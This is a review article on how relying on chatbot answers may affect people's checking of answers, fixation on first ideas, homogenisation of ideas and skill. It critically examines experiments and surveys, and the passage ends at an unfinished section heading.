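# Acting on AI-generated answers: effects on human autonomy, skill and the range of new ideas

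## What is the worry about acting on AI answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini give finished answers to open questions, and many people now act on those answers. Researchers disagree about how this affects them. In an invented case that covers most of the disagreement, the manager of a furniture company asks a chatbot for a strategy to deal with falling sales. It gives her a plan to move upmarket, with fewer products, higher prices and a showroom in the capital. The plan reads well, and she adopts it the same afternoon. Six months later, the showroom is losing money. When her director asks what else the company could do, she can think only of versions of moving upmarket.

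### Four claims in one story

She took the plan without checking it, although the company's own records would have shown her that its customers buy on price. Automation bias, a term older than chatbots, is psychologists' name for the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily and discount evidence against it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how people in aviation and similar work overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and also acted on its wrong advice. Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) adds a System 3, the artificial reasoning that happens outside the brain. It also proposes a broader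 term than automation bias, cognitive surrender, for when someone adopts an AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny, so that it overrides both her intuition and her deliberation. Unlike automation bias, cognitive surrender can happen when there is no contrary evidence to discount, and even when the AI's answer is right.

Afterwards, she also could not think outside the frame that the plan had set. This is fixation, which means getting stuck on an example or a first solution, so that fewer alternatives come to mind. It could have happened even if she had checked every figure in the plan and found it sound.

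Managers at rival furniture companies may have asked the same chatbot a similar question. If they all received and followed a plan to move upmarket, the industry now has one strategy where it used to have several. This would be homogenisation, in which different people's ideas or texts become more alike. Homogenisation occurs across a group, so nobody could detect it by studying only this one manager.

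The last claim is about her skill at making strategy. She has been deskilled if she was once good at it but lost the skill through lack of practice. If she is new to the job and never gained the skill because the chatbot did the work she would have practised on, she has failed to learn. The two claims need different evidence, because showing deskilling requires proof that she had the skill to begin with.

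Any of these four claims can be true while the others are false, so an experiment that confirms one lends little support to the other three. One manager may test the plan against her records, reject half of it, and still find that her own proposals keep returning to showrooms. Another may accept the plan unread and forget it by the following week, without becoming fixated on it. If the chatbot gave each manager a different plan, they could all become fixated while the industry stayed as varied as before. Homogenisation could occur even if each manager considered more options than before, provided they all considered the same ones. Skill can fade in someone who checks everything, because checking a plan is different practice from writing one. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a workshop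 with 56 researchers and designers, describes this change in office work: people produce less material themselves and spend more of their effort deciding how to use AI and how to assess what it returns. It also discusses critical thinking, learning and creativity under separate headings.

All four involve cognitive offloading, handing a mental task to an outside aid such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot. Offloading isn't harmful in itself. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when supposed laziness is just a shift of effort, since someone who saves an hour on one part of a job can spend it on another. The manager may have used her hour to settle a warehouse dispute that no one else could.

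The claim that people lose autonomy goes further than the claim that they lose skill. Autonomy is the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions by them. A person can hand over a task such as long division, lose some skill at it and remain fully in charge of her life. Whether unchecked acceptance of AI answers, fixation or lost skill ever adds up to a loss of autonomy depends on what autonomy requires, which is a philosophical question that test scores alone cannot settle.

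### An old worry at a new scale

The worry that relying on a tool weakens people's own abilities is far older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the gift of writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memory, and will seem wise without being so. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a plant but leave the human operator to take over when something goes wrong. An operator who no longer runs the plant day to day loses the skill needed in an emergency. Later researchers described a "Google effect", in which people remember a fact less well when they know they can look it up, and linked reliance on satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) suggest that sustained reliance on AI may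 weaken people's capacity to come up with ideas.

This history is only limited evidence about AI. Gupta and Shabista propose a hypothesis and ways to test it, and remembering facts or routes is much narrower than having ideas. The studies of earlier devices are also less alarming than their reputation suggests. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers but deliberately looked only for harms, so it cannot show whether digital technology does more harm than good. Even so, it reports that the overall effects on memory are typically small, and that broad reviews find fears of "digital dementia" vastly overstated. The precedents make the worry about AI reasonable to investigate but don't settle it either way, particularly because a chatbot returns the strategy itself, while a search engine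 returns pages that someone still has to read and combine.

The scale of use is new as well. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users as of September. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that a month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year. Many people presumably use both, so the figures can't be added together. OpenAI's figure may also overcount people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI's own researchers, who acknowledged that someone with two accounts, or a visitor who clears their browser cookies, can be counted twice. Even so, a small average effect of acting on AI answers would touch a very large number of people.

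### "Cognitive inertia"

The term "cognitive inertia" has meant different things in different fields, so it is an imprecise label for the manager who cannot get away from the upmarket plan. The social psychologist William McGuire introduced it in 1960 for a delay in the way opinions adjust to one another. Suppose a conclusion holds only if two independent premises are both true, and someone gives each premise a probability of 0.5. She should then give the conclusion 0.25. If a persuasive message raises her confidence in one premise to 0.8, she should raise the conclusion to 0.40, even if the message never mentioned it. McGuire had people rate linked statements, then showed them persuasive messages a week later. Their opinions on the unmentioned conclusions at first moved only about half as far as consistency required, but caught up after another week. This temporary lag is nearly the opposite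 of being stuck on one idea. Clinicians, by contrast, use the term for a symptom of apathy, in which a patient lacks the drive to form plans or switch between ways of thinking.

The usage closest to the manager's predicament comes from research on business strategy. In *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, Hodgkinson (1997) tested whether people in business keep seeing their competitors the same way after the market has changed. At the start of a recession in the British property market, 208 respondents from 58 estate agencies filled in detailed questionnaires about their own firm and its rivals. Between 12 and 18 months later, when the recession was well established, 114 of them, from 41 firms, did so again. Their views of the competition had hardly changed. Hodgkinson calls this entirely consistent with cognitive inertia, but it is also consistent with other explanations. A slump that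 hits every agency alike may leave their relative positions much as they were, in which case the respondents' unchanged views were accurate. Nearly half of the original respondents did not return the second questionnaire, and they may have been the ones whose views had changed most.

The estate agents presumably built up their picture of the market through their own experience of the trade, while the manager got hers from a chatbot in a few seconds. Applied to AI, cognitive inertia can usefully mean staying with the frame that an AI's answer has set, but experimenters seldom measure that directly. Instead, they measure fixation, for instance by counting how many features of an example reappear in people's own designs, or anchoring, the pull of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgement. The manager's problem is closer to fixation. Tankelevitch and colleagues relay a concern that designers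 who receive polished images from an AI start adjusting them before they have worked out what the problem is, and they warn that AI can narrow people's attention to particular ideas if it is used too early. Neither measure, taken in a single session, can show that a frame lasts for a year and a half, as the picture of the market held by Hodgkinson's estate agents did.

### When to measure, and against whom

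Researchers can test for an effect while people are using the AI, just after they lose access to it, or months later. An effect found at one of these times can't be assumed to exist at the others. For example, a group of writers might produce very similar stories while using a chatbot, then return to their usual variety as soon as they stop.

Long before chatbots, educational psychologists distinguished what people can do with a computer from how using it changes their later thinking. Salomon, in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* (1990), called these effects *with* and effects *of* the computer. The distinction does not imply that the lasting effects must be harmful, and Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), who developed it in *Partners in Cognition*, were hopeful about them. They were interested in improvements that learners would carry away from the computer, and they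 argued that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully a person engages with it.

A little arithmetic makes it exact. Unaided performance is how well a person does with no AI available. The after-effect is the difference in unaided performance between people who used AI earlier and comparable people who did not:

after-effect = unaided score of former users − unaided score of never-users

Suppose a group of students scores 90 on a test with an AI's help and 60 on a similar test without it, while comparable students who never had the AI score 70. The after-effect is the difference between the two unassisted scores, 60 − 70, or minus 10.

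It is easy to look at the fall from 90 to 60 and conclude that the AI has done damage, but the fall alone shows nothing of the kind. A cyclist who gets off her bicycle slows down at once, and nobody infers that cycling has weakened her legs. Some or all of the 30 points may be help that the students no longer have. To find out how much, one needs the never-users, and the same fall is compatible with a loss, with no change and with a gain:

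| Never-users' unaided score | Boost while using AI (90 minus that score) | After-effect (60 minus that score) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | +20 | −10 |
| 60 | +30 | 0 |
| 50 | +40 | +10 |

In the top row, scores fall by 30 points, of which 20 come from withdrawing the AI's help and 10 are a real loss. In the bottom row, the former users' scores fall just as steeply, but they still do better unaided than people who never used the AI.

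Even a true after-effect of minus 10 could mean either that the AI users lost skill or that they learned less than the never-users, and only a test given before the AI is introduced can show which. If both groups started at 70 and the AI users fell to 60, they lost skill. If both started at 50, and the never-users reached 70 through practice while the AI users reached only 60, the AI users learned less.

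It matters just as much that the groups are comparable. When an experimenter randomly assigns people to use AI or not, the groups should be alike at the start, apart from chance differences. If people choose for themselves, those who find a task hard may be more likely to use AI, so any gap between the groups may have existed beforehand. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. This is a correlation between two self-reported measures, so it doesn't measure an after-effect of using AI.

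Test results also depend on timing. People may score poorly on their first day without AI only because their routine has changed, and a week of ordinary work would fix that. Deskilling may take months of disuse to appear, so an hour-long experiment could miss it. Researchers therefore have to report how long people used the AI and how long they had been without it when tested. Bengio and colleagues mention that clinicians' unaided detection of tumours fell after some months of AI support. That finding comes from long exposure, but it does not show whether the skill would return.

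Unaided scores may matter even if the AI is always available. In 1991, Salomon and colleagues asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. Someone who takes the joint view can be content with the joint score of 90. But that score depends in part on whether the person notices when the machine is wrong, which may well draw on the same skill that the unaided test measures.

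Few studies compare people who used AI with a proper comparison group months later, as measuring the full effect would require. Žnidarič and colleagues collected 584 empirical papers, with searches that ran to August 2025. Only 21 dealt with AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. Bengio and colleagues likewise found little research that follows the same users over time. Most experiments look at people while they are still using the AI, which is also when they either check an answer or accept it unchecked.

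## Do people check an AI's answer before they act on it?

People can check an answer without showing it, so experimenters usually plant errors in an AI's answers and count how many of those errors people accept. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which Shaw and Nave introduced the idea of cognitive surrender, reports three experiments of this kind. All three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions in advance. In total, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles.

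The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

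### Puzzles with a planted error

In a laboratory experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles. Shaw and Nave randomly chose 121 of them to work alone and gave the other 238 a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that they could consult if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants who had the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

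People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15). These averages include puzzles on which nobody consulted the chatbot, so the effect on people who did was presumably larger. Participants with the chatbot were on average 77% confident in their answers, against 65% for those without it, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy.

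Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure makes people defer more to the chatbot. They gave 485 people the chatbot for every puzzle but one, and limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. With the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right, which more than made up for the lost time, but only 12% of those on which it was wrong. The limit did not clearly make people less selective, since they followed 72% of the wrong answers they saw with it and 75% without it.

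Money and feedback made a bigger difference. In an experiment with 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the payments and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

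People deferred more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on a short intelligence test, or had less "need for cognition", psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thought. Across the experiments, the odds that someone would follow a wrong answer rather than correctly override it were about 4.4 times as high for each standard deviation of extra trust. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised the trust they reported, just as trust may have led them to rely on it.

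### Surrender or ordinary error?

Shaw and Nave define offloading as having the machine help with part of the work while still reasoning, and surrender as no longer reasoning. But in their experiments, they classified each case by the person's answer. When someone opened the chat and received a wrong answer, they counted following it as surrender and overriding it with the right answer as offloading. By this measure, 73% of such cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

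This scoring can't show whether anyone stopped thinking. A participant who worked out 10 cents for the bat-and-ball problem by herself, and then found that the chatbot agreed, would count as having surrendered. Such cases can't be rare, because the planted error was always the tempting answer and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who distrusted the chatbot and solved the puzzle entirely by herself would count as offloading. The scoring also leaves out every case in which the chatbot was right, although people can surrender just as easily in those cases.

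The fall in accuracy below that of people working alone is better evidence. If people had followed wrong advice only where they would have made the same mistake anyway, their accuracy would have stayed near 46%, but it fell by 14 points. If the whole fall came from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. That means that in roughly 27 of every 100 such cases, someone missed an answer that they would have found alone. People followed the wrong answer in 80 of every 100 such cases, and in most of the rest of those 80 they may have made the same mistake without the chatbot. This estimate is rough, because people who consult a chatbot may be worse at puzzles than those who don't.

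The same problem affects the finding that time pressure favours surrender over offloading. According to Shaw and Nave, offloading fell by about 12 percentage points under time pressure, but the share of people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one rose by about 8. Surrender therefore rose by only about 4 points.

In some settings, people reject correct AI advice more often than they accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this both among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and among the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. These participants had already committed to an answer that they could compare with the advice, while Shaw and Nave's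 participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle. That difference may explain much of the contrast, though the tasks differed in other ways too.

### When deferring pays

People follow a doctor's advice or a railway timetable without checking it, and are usually right to do so. If an AI is usually reliable, accepting its answers may be just as sensible. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best policy.

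Their results allow a rough calculation of how reliable the AI has to be. Let *a* be the probability that it is right. Having it available adds 25 points to accuracy when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong, so on average:

net change = 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15

This is positive whenever *a* exceeds 15/40, or 0.375. An AI that is right 90% of the time would add 21 points, and one that is right half the time would add 5. The laboratory result was close to the second figure. The chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, yet the people who had it solved about 51% overall, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. The chatbot group also had no reason to suspect sabotage. Someone who has found a chatbot good at puzzles may reasonably expect it to be right about the next one.

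The sum assumes, however, that the gain and the loss are the same for everyone. Results from the experiment with payments and feedback show that they are not:

| Group | Accuracy without AI | When AI was right | When AI was wrong | Break-even *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.36 |
| Later experiment, no payments or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.31 |
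| Later experiment, payments and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.53 |

People who were trying harder did much better without AI, so a right answer from the chatbot helped them less and a wrong one hurt them more. A chatbot that was right half the time did not help them. The break-even points are approximate because the figures without AI in the last two rows rest on a single puzzle per person, but it makes sense that more capable people need a more reliable AI to benefit from its help.

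The calculation also gives every answer equal weight. If each answer lost through bad advice does ten times as much harm as each answer gained does good, the break-even point rises from 0.375 to about 0.86. A drug dose therefore needs more checking than a price on a shopping list, even when the AI is equally reliable about both. The calculation also counts only today's answers. If working on a problem teaches people something that reading the solution doesn't, deferring puts them at a disadvantage later, when they have to manage without the AI. These experiments didn't measure that effect because they had no later test.

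In the two later experiments, participants without payments or time limits solved 47% and 42% of the puzzles they did without the chatbot, close to the 46% among laboratory participants who never had it. This weakly suggests that using a chatbot for a few minutes did not impair their reasoning, but the comparison is between separate groups and doesn't show the effect of longer use.

People who defer to an AI also depend on how often it declines to answer instead of guessing. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60% of someone's questions. On the remaining questions, the first guesses wrongly half the time and the second 5% of the time, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first model's answers are then right 75% of the time, and the second's about 97%. By the calculation above, either model would help the average puzzle-solver if she uses her own judgement whenever it declines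 to answer. But the first would give her many more confident errors, which may be worded no differently from its correct answers.

So the argument from reliability succeeds when a person has good reason to think the AI is reliable on the kind of question she is asking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference that goes beyond what a system has been shown to do. Someone who asks for the capital of a country is delegating appropriately. The furniture manager probably wasn't, because she had no record of how the chatbot's business strategies had turned out, and her own company's sales figures could have given her information that the chatbot didn't have.

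Checking can still be useful. By the same calculation, catching every wrong answer could save at most 15(1 − *a*) points, which is 7.5 points if the AI is right half the time but less than 1 if it is right 95% of the time. For low-stakes questions, checking every answer from a very reliable AI may therefore take more effort than it is worth. People who check can also reject correct answers, as the cadets often did.

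### Checking figures in company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 American crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, a task closer to office work than puzzles are. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure presented as the AI's reading of the table, and the worker had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

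Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This extra effort made them flag fewer suggestions and miss more errors, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence of automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so they were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics.

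Most of the workers were evidently checking the suggestions. Someone who accepted all seven would have scored only 43%. The workers took nearly a minute per table, and they spent about as long on the wrong suggestions as on the right ones. Whether they caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, which they could spot by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. On one table the suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. People can therefore check an answer carefully and still act on an error if they lack the knowledge to recognise it.

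Early mistakes by the AI did not make people more cautious. Workers who first saw three wrong suggestions treated later ones in much the same way as workers who first saw three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect either. People did respond to payments in Shaw and Nave's experiment, perhaps because the payments went to everyone who answered correctly and came with immediate feedback.

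Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views let more errors through, while the sceptics rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, but were more accurate overall. That may be partly because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same sceptics might do worse than people who trust it. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI helped or harmed the workers overall.

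Crowdworkers may also have less reason to check an AI's answer than people whose own work depends on it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with experiments that didn't. Five that found it used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others found much weaker evidence of bias among experts doing tasks that resembled their real jobs. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. These dozen studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they are a reason not to apply the rates from online experiments directly to professional work.

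### What workers and students report

Surveys ask about people's ordinary work and study, where nobody has planted errors. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly to describe three times they had used it. Respondents said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%). For instance, some had compared the output with outside sources or run the code to see whether it worked. Critical thinking also included wording the request carefully, so people may have checked a smaller share of the outputs.

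Respondents who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those more confident in their own ability were more likely to. They also said that critical thinking generally took less effort with AI than without it. Neither finding shows that respondents had become worse at critical thinking, and one would expect a useful tool to reduce effort. Lee and colleagues also found the shift from producing material to assessing it that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe, and they note that someone who uses AI output unedited may have judged it carefully and found nothing to change.

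Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, makes the stronger claim that AI use weakens critical thinking itself. The survey of 666 people, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found a link between heavier AI use and weaker critical thinking, and Gerlich argues that cognitive offloading explains it. But the published figures are inconsistent, even in a version corrected in September 2025. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, which would mean that the two measures share about 24% or 46% of their variation. Gerlich presents a further table as showing that critical thinking differs by level of AI use, but it has rows for education, gender, occupation and age and none for AI use. The sample is also unusual, with respondents who came through social media and similar channels and 48% of whom had doctorates.

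Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, routine use of it and three habits of mind. A student one standard deviation higher in AI use reported critical thinking about 0.41 standard deviations lower. The gap was larger for reflection, the habit of monitoring one's own understanding, at 0.66, and smaller for the wish to understand why things work, at 0.21. The researchers relied on theory when they modelled trust as leading to use and use as leading to weaker habits. They acknowledge that a one-time survey yields "associations rather than causation".

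Students who reflect less may use AI more because they already dislike puzzling things out, rather than reflecting less because they use AI. Shaw and Nave's experiments offer some evidence for this. People who opened the chat more often enjoyed effortful thinking less, and seven puzzles are unlikely to have changed so stable a trait. A third factor could also produce the correlation. A student with too many deadlines, for example, may both use AI more and reflect less, and would still reflect less without AI.

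Self-reports add another difficulty. Someone who takes pride in thinking independently may overstate how critically she thinks and understate how often she asks a chatbot, which would produce a negative correlation between the two even if they were unrelated. People who defer to a chatbot without noticing can't report it, and in Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's confidence even though about half of its answers were wrong. A questionnaire could therefore miss real harm or suggest harm that isn't there. To show that AI use lowers critical thinking, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use AI or do without it for some months, then measure how critically they think.

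## Does an AI's first answer fix how people think about a problem?

The furniture manager could have rejected the chatbot's plan and still been fixated on it. Researchers usually study fixation by measuring how many ideas people come up with, how varied those ideas are, and how closely they resemble an example or the AI's suggestions, rather than by planting errors.

### How one idea could crowd out others

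De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that a "human bottleneck", a limit in how people think or work together, often holds back innovation, and that AI can ease some of these limits while making others worse. One such limit is fixation, and they explain step by step how AI deepens it when people use it naively, passively adopting what the model produces.

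The model begins by offering a typical idea. It learned to write by predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of existing writing, and this training favours common ideas over rare ones. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes its output even more conventional if the raters prefer familiar answers. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment on how fixation appears in text and image generators, and applies the term to the models themselves.

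The first idea also influences the ones that follow, because a model generates new text from what is already in the conversation. If the manager asks for more suggestions, the model might offer her a loyalty scheme for wealthy customers and a partnership with an interior designer, which are new ideas but still part of the plan to move upmarket.

The last step happens in her memory. Ideas she has just read come to mind easily. When she searches for something different, she keeps retrieving them, and they block alternatives she would otherwise have thought of.

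For this last step, De Freitas and colleagues rely on laboratory work by Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) rather than a test of their own. Smith and colleagues asked people to invent things such as toys or creatures from another planet. Some participants first saw examples that had features in common, such as four legs, antennae and a tail. Their own creatures had those features more often than the creatures of people who saw no examples, and telling them to make something very different did not remove the effect. Memory researchers have found something similar. People who memorise a list of words and then see some of them as a reminder recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminder.

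But seeing an example can apparently influence people's ideas without reducing how many they produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiments of Jansson and Smith (1991), who gave designers a problem either with or without an example solution. Those who saw the example produced designs that were more like it, but they produced about as many designs as the others.

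De Freitas and colleagues also report that a language model's ideas become much more varied, at least up to a point, when a prompt tells it to list short ideas and then make them bolder and more distinct. The same instruction has almost no effect on the variety of people's ideas. The manager may therefore gain little from trying to think differently, though she could get a different plan by rewording her request.

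### Other reasons for having no second idea

The manager could also fail to offer her director an alternative for reasons that have nothing to do with blocked recall.

A business owner may follow a chatbot's first answer even though she can still think of alternatives. The answer may anchor her. If the chatbot recommended raising prices by 30%, she might settle on 20%, although she would have chosen 5% by herself, and still easily think of other figures. It may also persuade her. She may be able to name several strategies but believe that moving upmarket is the best, perhaps only because the plan reads so well. De Freitas and colleagues warn that fluent AI text can lead people to rate an idea highly whatever its quality. Or she may have stopped looking once she had a plan that seemed good enough, and could probably come up with five more strategies if offered a bonus.

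Counting ideas can't show whether people are fixated on an AI's first answer or have just done less of the work themselves, because they produce fewer ideas both when they are stuck and when they stop early. The variety of the ideas is more informative. If people produce fewer ideas but the ideas are as varied as before, they have probably just done less of the work. Fixation is more likely if they keep producing ideas, but all of one kind.

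### Brainstorming with a language model

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) reports an experiment that measured both. The participants, 75 people who were nearly all informatics students, had ten minutes to suggest ways to reduce food waste. Thirty-eight worked alone. The other 37 had a button that had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generate three ideas at a time, and they could copy any they liked into their own list. They had to press the button at least once.

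People with the button wrote fewer ideas of their own, a median of four compared with five. But their ideas covered about as many categories as those of people working alone, and judges found no clear difference in novelty or usefulness. This looks more like people doing less of the work than like fixation. Those who asked for more suggestions also wrote fewer ideas themselves (a correlation of −0.42), which fits this interpretation, though people who had run out of ideas may have pressed the button more often. The experiment was small and could reliably detect only differences of at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it might have missed a moderate narrowing in the range of ideas.

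With the copied AI ideas included, however, people with the button listed a median of seven ideas in five categories, compared with five ideas in three categories for people working alone. The ideas they picked as their best were also more novel, scoring 3.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.9. So the AI widened the list but not the range of ideas people thought of themselves. The wider list may be all a manager needs if she has to produce a strategy by Friday, but it will help her less if her director rejects everything on it and asks for other ideas.

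One participant wrote that "my thought process was being governed by the AI", while others said it had shown them areas they hadn't considered. These impressions are a poor guide to what happened, because people who felt more stimulated by the AI's ideas did not write more ideas of their own, or more varied ones.

### Thinking first or asking first

If reading an AI's ideas blocks other ideas, people who think alone first should do better. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people, who had to give as many arguments as they could for a health claim (for example, that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse). Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas before opening it.

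People who had the AI from the start wrote ideas that overlapped more with the AI's wording (0.90 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.65 for the other group). They also wrote fewer ideas, averaging 3.9 compared with 5.6, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The variety of each person's ideas did not clearly differ between the groups.

Only the difference in overlap is firm, and the experiment's design partly guaranteed it. People in the second group wrote at least three of their 5.6 ideas before they saw any from the AI, so more than half of their ideas began without its influence. A fairer test would compare only the ideas that each group wrote after seeing the AI's. Having to write three ideas first could also explain some of the gap in the number of ideas, because people who do so are likely to end up with more than three. Since everyone had the AI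 at some point, the experiment can't show whether it narrowed anyone's thinking compared with having no AI.

The order did affect how people felt about the work. Those who started with the AI rated their control over the writing at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 4.4 in the other group. Their confidence in their creativity fell from 5.1 before the task to 4.6 after it, while the other group's hardly changed. People who doubt their creativity may give up sooner on the next problem, but the experiment had only one task, so it couldn't test this.

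Older research on examples from other people doesn't settle which order is better. Qin and colleagues cite Kohn and Smith, who found that seeing other people's ideas while brainstorming made participants' own ideas less diverse. But they also cite research in which seeing examples early or repeatedly improved creativity.

### Are human examples any better?

Kohn and Smith's result suggests the main objection to blaming AI for fixation, which is that people also get ideas from colleagues, textbooks and rival products. The early laboratory studies demonstrated fixation with examples that people had made. De Freitas and colleagues describe the same trade-off in online design contests, where letting entrants see the leading entries raises the average quality but makes the designs much less original. To show that AI is worse than the sources it replaces, an experiment needs a group that sees human-made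 examples instead.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to spend 20 minutes sketching characters for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone first saw an example, drawn by the researchers, with 14 distinctive features. A third then worked without further help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the AI image generator Midjourney. Two raters who did not know the aims of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch.

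The researchers' estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the features when people had no help, 33% when they had image search and 35% when they had Midjourney. Both tools therefore seem to have increased fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that AI increased it more, but a two-point gap is far too small to support that in groups of 20. Image search was at least as harmful in other ways. It reduced the number of sketches more than Midjourney did, and Midjourney's effect on the number disappeared once the researchers allowed for time spent away from sketching. Sketches were less varied with either tool, but those estimates were very uncertain.

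The fixation score counts features of the researchers' example, not features of the images that Midjourney produced. It therefore shows that the AI images didn't free people from the example they saw first. The images may have made people more fixated on it, for instance if their requests to Midjourney described something similar. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also noticed that some participants moved from copying the example to copying the AI's images. The score doesn't count features copied from those images, so it may understate how fixated these participants were.

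The other experiments described so far have no comparable group. The brainstorming experiment compared using AI with working alone, and the experiment by Qin and colleagues compared using the same AI earlier and later. Neither can show whether a chatbot's suggestions narrow people's thinking more than a colleague's would.

People also become fixated on their own ideas when they work alone, so working alone is not a neutral baseline. In chess experiments described in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, expert players saw positions that they could win with either a well-known five-step sequence or a less familiar three-step one. Most chose the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one, although experts in such experiments often believe that they are looking for something better. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* uses the term "cognitive inertia"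 for the tendency of people who brainstorm alone to follow a single train of thought, which other people's ideas are supposed to interrupt. On this view, the chatbot might have helped the manager move past a plan of her own that she had been repeating for years.

### When AI widens the search

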